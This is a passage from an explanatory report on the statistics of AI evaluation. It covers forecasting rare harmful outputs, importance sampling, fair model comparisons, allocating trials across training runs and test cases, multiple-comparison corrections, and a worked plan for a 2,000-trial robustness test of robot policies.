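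They first convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions the share S of queries with scores above ψ eventually follows a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To forecast the score of the riskiest of n queries, they set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

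Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. On this line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast probability for the riskiest query is therefore about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460, among 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 among 100,000.

The forecast is reliable only if the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve and future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The second condition may not hold if attackers adapt to the model.

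Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72 percent of the time.

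The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. Since 72 percent of them missed by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 on average. An evaluator can use such a forecast as a warning, but not to distinguish two models with similar risks. The researchers also used their forecasts to decide which of two models would generate the more dangerous query for a given budget. They chose correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79 percent of the time.

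The choice of test queries matters because a slight rewording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request harmfully. For one of 25 paraphrases of that request, the chance was 19 percent.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Whether a special method saves anything depends on how rare the failure is, because learning a good proposal has a cost of its own. Yang and colleagues included this cost in their comparison with ordinary sampling. Their method retrains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. In one experiment, the event was that GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, wrote three chosen words in order within ten tokens. The table gives the number of samples each method needed to estimate the probability to within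 a factor of ten, 95 percent of the time:

| True probability | Ordinary samples | Importance samples | Ordinary cost ÷ total cost of importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 170,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

Importance sampling always needed fewer samples, but it took less computation overall only for events rarer than about 1 in 20,000. This threshold will differ for other models and failures. These events were also unusually convenient, because the researchers could tell the training program exactly which words to favour. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different estimator. For half of the targets, it needed at most 0.8 percent of the computation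 that ordinary sampling would need for the same precision, but for some common targets it needed more than ordinary sampling.

Liu and colleagues compared several methods, using the same number of samples for each. Their own method generates many texts at once. At intervals, it copies unfinished texts that seem likely to become toxic and drops some of the others, adjusting the texts' statistical weights to compensate. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, while another was less than half as efficient.

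They also report that their best versions came closer to the reference probability than two proposal-based methods, including Angell and colleagues'. But the reference came from about a million ordinary samples, which at this probability contain only 13 toxic stories. The reference estimate therefore has a standard error of about 28 percent of its value, too large to establish which method's average was most accurate.

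The ranking of methods can also depend on which errors matter most. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling beat extrapolation from a model's internal activations, and that both beat ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not normally know. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest events. The older activation method tended to overestimate, and it did better than Parulekar and Liu's new method when they penalised underestimates heavily. When they penalised both kinds of error about equally, the new method usually did better.

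### Finding a failure and comparing two models

Finding a single failure proves that a model can fail but gives little information about how often it will. A search can stop at the first failure, but estimating the failure rate requires accounting for every common way of failing. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find a failure so rare that it would never occur in use.

Failures found by searching against one model also give an unfair comparison with another. Suppose models A and B each fail on 1 percent of cases, and each also fails on 30 percent of the cases where the other fails. An evaluator searches against A, collects 100 of its failures and runs both models on them. A fails on all 100 and B on about 30, so B looks much more reliable. Searching against B would give the opposite result.

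Including equal numbers of cases from a search against each model removes this advantage only if both searches were equally good, and the result is still not a failure rate. It is better to draw cases from an equal mixture of a proposal for A and a proposal for B, run both models on every case, and weight each result by P/G, where P is the ordinary distribution and G is the mixture. Both estimates are then failure rates on the ordinary distribution. Kim and colleagues used a separate proposal for each model, but the error rates they report are comparable for the same reason.

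Comparing training methods also requires several training runs. Uesato and colleagues tested five driving agents, and the expected number of random episodes before a crash ranged from 200 to 2,700 across them.

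## Dividing a fixed evaluation budget

An evaluator who can run 2,000 trials could split them between two trained models or among twenty, and could use ten test cases or a thousand. The best division depends on how much training runs, test cases and trials each add to the uncertainty in a method's score.

### Three parts of the uncertainty

Suppose an evaluator trains R models with one method and tests them on C cases, in n trials altogether. The variance of the method's average score is roughly

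V_run / R + V_case / C + V_trial / n.

V_run measures how much the models' true scores differ between training runs, V_case how much the cases differ in difficulty, and V_trial how much the result varies when the same model attempts the same case again. Conditions sampled from a larger set add a term of the same form as the one for cases. Running more trials with the same models and cases reduces only the V_trial term.

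Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these parts for a small network that learned to find a red ball in a simulated maze. The experiment used 30 training runs and 64 maps, with repeated trials to separate the parts. The table shows what each would contribute with one trial per model and map. It includes a small extra part, for models that do unusually well or badly on particular maps:

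| Source | Variance | Divided by | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 0.0032 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Maps | 0.0911 | 64 | 3.8 |
| Models suited to particular maps | 0.0184 | 1,920 | 0.3 |
| Trials | 0.1313 | 1,920 | 0.8 |

The total standard error is 4.01 points. Running three trials on each map instead of one would lower it only to 3.95, while running one trial on each of 128 maps would lower it to 2.9.

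The sum should include the part for maps only if the claim extends beyond the maps tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, draws the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Reveron-Fonseca also trained a network with memory and compared the two networks. Estimating the gap between them to within 5 points would take 21 pairs of training runs if the claim covers only those 64 maps, and 178 pairs if it covers new maps too.

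Repeated trials help most when the measure itself is noisy. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that detecting a 5-point gap in success rate on the fixed maps takes 43 pairs of runs with one trial per map, 36 with three, and about 32 even with unlimited trials. But a yes-or-no verdict on whether each run had learned the task was 76 percent noise, and evaluating each run three times cut the number of pairs needed to detect a 10-point difference from 93 to 46.

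For language models, new questions are usually a better use of the budget than repeated answers to the same questions. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, asking every question twice lowers the variance of the score by a third, while asking twice as many questions requires the same number of answers and halves it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80 percent of the variance on MMLU, a set of exam questions, to the choice of questions. Its procedure therefore adds questions until none are left and only then tries different wordings of the prompt.

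Repeating steps can greatly reduce the number of questions a fixed budget covers. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) tests systems that search for evidence and then read it to answer a question. With two searches per question, a budget of about 34 million tokens could cover 446 questions if the system read the evidence once, or 174 questions if it read the evidence five times.

### How many training runs

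If the tests are large, variation between training runs dominates. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and δ the difference between methods worth detecting. For 80 percent power, the sample-size formula becomes

training runs per method ≈ 15.7 × s² / δ².

The 50 ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images and 0.1 points on clean images. To detect a 2-point difference on pixelated images between two methods that vary this much, an evaluator needs 15.7 × 2.4² / 2², or about 23, training runs of each. For clean images, the same formula gives 0.04, so one run of each is enough.

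The figure of 23 runs per method is uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, 50 runs narrow the standard deviation only to between 2.0 and 3.0 points, which corresponds to 16 to 35 runs per method.

Each of those networks was tested on 50,000 pixelated images, more than this comparison needs. With 2,000 images per network, chance in individual answers would raise the requirement only from 23 runs to about 26. If one training run costs as much as k trials, the cheapest design uses about

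√( k × V_trial / V_run )

trials per run. For the pixelated images, V_trial / V_run is about 276 when every trial uses a new image, so V_trial here includes differences in difficulty. If training a network costs as much as 10,000 trials, the best number is about 1,700 trials per run.

Few developers can afford 23 runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied how reliable results are with fewer runs. They ran five reinforcement-learning algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, a benchmark on which most papers had used three or five runs. They drew small samples from the 100 runs to see how much the results varied. The usual summary, the median score over games, needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable.

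For experiments with three to ten runs, "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. The bootstrap redraws the runs within each game many times at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score each time. The middle 95 percent of these scores form the interval. With ten runs, the intervals contained the true score about as often as they should, but with three they were too narrow. The interval accounts for variation across training runs but not across games, because the games stay fixed.

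Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less than the median, but it is risky as the main measure of robustness because it may drop the runs or conditions in which a method fails, which an ordinary mean of success rates includes.

### When there is only one run

An evaluator who tests only one model per method can claim a difference between the two models, but not between the methods. That is often enough for a buyer, who may only need to know, for example, which of two robot policies succeeds more often when the camera is blurred.

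When only one model from each method is tested, a claim about the methods needs evidence from elsewhere about V_run, the variance between runs. If both methods have a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, the two models' scores must differ by at least 6.7 points for the difference to be significant. The true difference between the methods must be about 9.5 points for an 80 percent chance of a significant result.

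*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared versions of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. The researchers trained each version with three seeds, and on 25 of 34 measures the winning version changed with the seed, so a single run could have picked the wrong winner. For a second comparison, with five times as much training data, their budget allowed only one seed. They argue that one was broadly sufficient because those versions differed much more.

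That is a reasonable argument for a large gap, but variation measured in a smaller experiment may not carry over. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) warns that variation between runs can rise sharply at some training set sizes, even though it falls at others. A developer who can't repeat pretraining can often repeat fine-tuning, and so make claims about fine-tuning methods applied to that one pretrained model.

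### Trials that share a task or scene

Ten attempts in the same scene tell an evaluator less than ten attempts in different scenes, because whatever makes the scene hard affects all ten. Suppose trials come in groups of m, and the results of two trials in the same group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is larger than for independent trials by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

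Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. If a robot makes ten attempts in each of 20 scenes and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 200 attempts provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. When two methods attempt the same cases, ρ refers to the differences between their results and is often smaller, because part of the shared difficulty cancels.

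Miller measured this effect in language benchmarks. MGSM has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated as if all the questions were independent. Squaring this gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions provide about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that evaluators often overlook such grouping.

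Trials of the same trained model also form a group. On pixelated images, the correlation ρ between two answers from the same ResNet-50 network, measured relative to the average over all runs, is only about 0.0036. But with 50,000 images per network, the design effect is about 180, so those 50,000 trials provide about as much evidence about the training method as 275 independent trials would.

In robotics, trials can also affect each other. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) tests factory tasks without resetting the scene between jobs, so a part that the robot drops may obstruct the next job. The safest analysis treats each uninterrupted session as one observation. A similar problem arises when a language model marks the answers, because its bias affects every score it gives. *CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates several language-model judges through the test cases.

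### Correcting for many comparisons

LIBERO-MOR, the robot benchmark with 22 perturbations at three severities, has 66 perturbed conditions. If two policies were equally good in all of them, one independent test per condition at the 5 percent level would still produce 3.3 significant differences on average, and the chance of at least one would be 97 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The evaluator sorts the P values and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, where k is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first P value that exceeds its threshold. With four P values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02 and 0.3, two are significant under Bonferroni and three under Holm.

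Both methods reduce statistical power. With 66 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00076, and detecting a given difference in one condition takes about 2.3 times as many trials as it would with a single test.

The simplest remedy is to choose one primary measure in advance, such as average success over all the perturbed conditions, because a single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Results for separate conditions can then be secondary, with a correction if the evaluator wants to claim that a method is better under a particular condition, such as fog. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* corrected for comparing several policies on the same task but not for the number of tasks, since the researchers thought that would make the thresholds too strict. For the overall comparison, they relied on results pooled over tasks.

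Setting a minimum difference in advance gives further protection. Reveron-Fonseca planned three main comparisons and required a difference of at least 15 points for two of them. One of those two compared the network that had memory to an equally large network that had no memory but received the time as an input. The network with memory was better by 3.3 points (P = 0.041 after Holm's correction). This difference was statistically significant but far below 15 points, so the hypothesis counted as unsupported.

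### Screening many conditions and confirming a few

When a difference might appear in only a few conditions and the evaluator doesn't know which, they can run a few trials in each of many conditions, pick the conditions that look most likely to show a difference, and test those again with new trials. The final test must exclude the screening results, just as it must exclude pilot results used to choose severities.

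Suppose that in one of 20 conditions, method A's model succeeds 80 percent of the time and method B's 50 percent. In the others, both succeed 65 percent of the time. An evaluator who divides 2,000 trials equally can run 50 per model in each condition. With a correction for 20 tests, the evaluator has a roughly 60 percent chance of detecting the difference.

A two-stage design could instead run 20 trials per model in each condition, using 800 trials in total, and then spend the other 1,200 on the five conditions with the largest gaps. Each of those gets 120 fresh trials per model, and the correction covers only five tests. The chance of detecting the difference rises to roughly 80 percent. Nearly all the remaining risk of missing it comes from the screening, which drops the important condition about one time in five. The evaluator should therefore report the dropped conditions as undecided,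 not as ties.

The same approach can save training runs. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) screened settings for very short language-model training runs, then repeated six of the settings with several seeds. The six included two of the best and two of the worst, which tests whether the screening had ranked them correctly. The seed explained less than half a percent of the variation in performance on ordinary text, but variation between seeds can be much larger on perturbed inputs.

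Each stage needs its own test cases. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide to automated tests of language models, tells evaluators to reserve a set of questions for the final result and not to look at it while adjusting prompts or settings. Reveron-Fonseca went further and generated 64 new maps that the software would open only after the analysis plan was fixed.

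### A plan for 2,000 trials

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two methods produces more robust robot policies in simulation. Earlier tests suggest that policies from both methods succeed about 95 percent of the time under nominal conditions. The developer can train 11 policies with each method and run 2,000 trials. Differences of less than 10 percentage points under perturbation are unimportant to the developer.

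| Stage | Policies per method | Conditions and cases | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1 | 8 perturbations at 5 severities, 5 cases each | 400 |
| Main test, perturbed | 10 | 8 perturbations at 2 severities, 4 cases each | 1,280 |
| Main test, nominal | The same 10 | 16 unperturbed cases | 320 |

**Conditions and severities.** The developer chooses the eight perturbations based on the robot's intended use, including changes to its cameras, instructions, motors and surroundings. The pilot runs ten trials per condition, enough to recognise when policies almost always succeed or almost always fail. For each perturbation, the developer pools the two pilot policies' results and picks one severity at which they usually succeed and one at which they usually fail. Pooling keeps the choice from depending on which method performs better. The developer then excludes the pilot policies and cases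 from the main evaluation.

**Pairing.** The developer matches each of the ten policies from method A with one from method B. Both policies in a pair attempt the same 80 cases from the same starting arrangements. Each pair gets new cases, so no scene appears in more than one pair and the ten pairs are independent.

The primary measure is A's average success over the 16 perturbed conditions minus B's, with every condition weighted equally. The developer computes this difference for each of the ten pairs and runs a paired t-test on the ten differences. This test accounts for variation between training runs as well as between trials. A test that treated all 1,280 trials as independent would miss the variation between training runs.

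The test's power depends on two guesses, that policies from the same method differ by about 3 points between runs and that paired policies disagree on 40 percent of perturbed cases. If both are right, each of the ten differences has a standard deviation of about 8.9 points. Their average then has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the test has 80 percent power to detect a gap of about 9 points. The pilot can be used to check the rate of disagreement but not the variation between runs. If either guess is wrong, the power will change, but the test will still be valid because it uses the actual spread of the ten differences.

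**Secondary measures.** The developer also reports the nominal difference and the eight differences for individual perturbations, using Holm's correction for the eight. Each perturbation gets only 80 trials per method, so these tests can reliably detect only gaps of nearly 30 points or more.

**Stopping rule.** The developer checks the results once, after five pairs, and stops only if P is below 0.001. Otherwise the developer runs all ten pairs, and the final result is significant if P is below 0.049. The total risk of a false alarm is at most 5 percent. The sequential tests by Snyder and colleagues would allow more frequent checks if the developer applied them to whole pairs of policies rather than to single trials.

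If P is above 0.049, the gap is not significant, and the developer checks for equivalence, which requires the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the gap to lie between −10 and +10 points. If the measured gap is 1 point, the interval runs from about −4 to +6, and the developer can say that the methods differ by less than 10 points on this mix of perturbations and severities. If the gap is 6 points, the interval runs from about 1 to 11, and the developer can only report that the result is inconclusive. Neither result is evidence about perturbations outside the eight or about rare failures.

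The developer writes all this down before the main test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this preregistration and considers it best practice.

The alternative is to spend all 2,000 trials on the nominal test, with 100 for each of ten policies per method. The table compares the two designs. Its nominal figures ignore variation between training runs, which would make both somewhat larger:

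| | The plan | All trials nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed trials per method in the final comparison | 640 | 0 |
| Smallest nominal difference reliably detected | About 7 points | About 3 points |
| Smallest perturbed difference reliably detected | About 9 points | None |
| Chance of a significant primary result if the methods tie nominally but differ by 10 points under perturbation | About 88% | 5% |

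The nominal design is better for comparing nominal scores. But if the methods' true nominal scores are equal, half of the design's few significant results will favour the less robust method.
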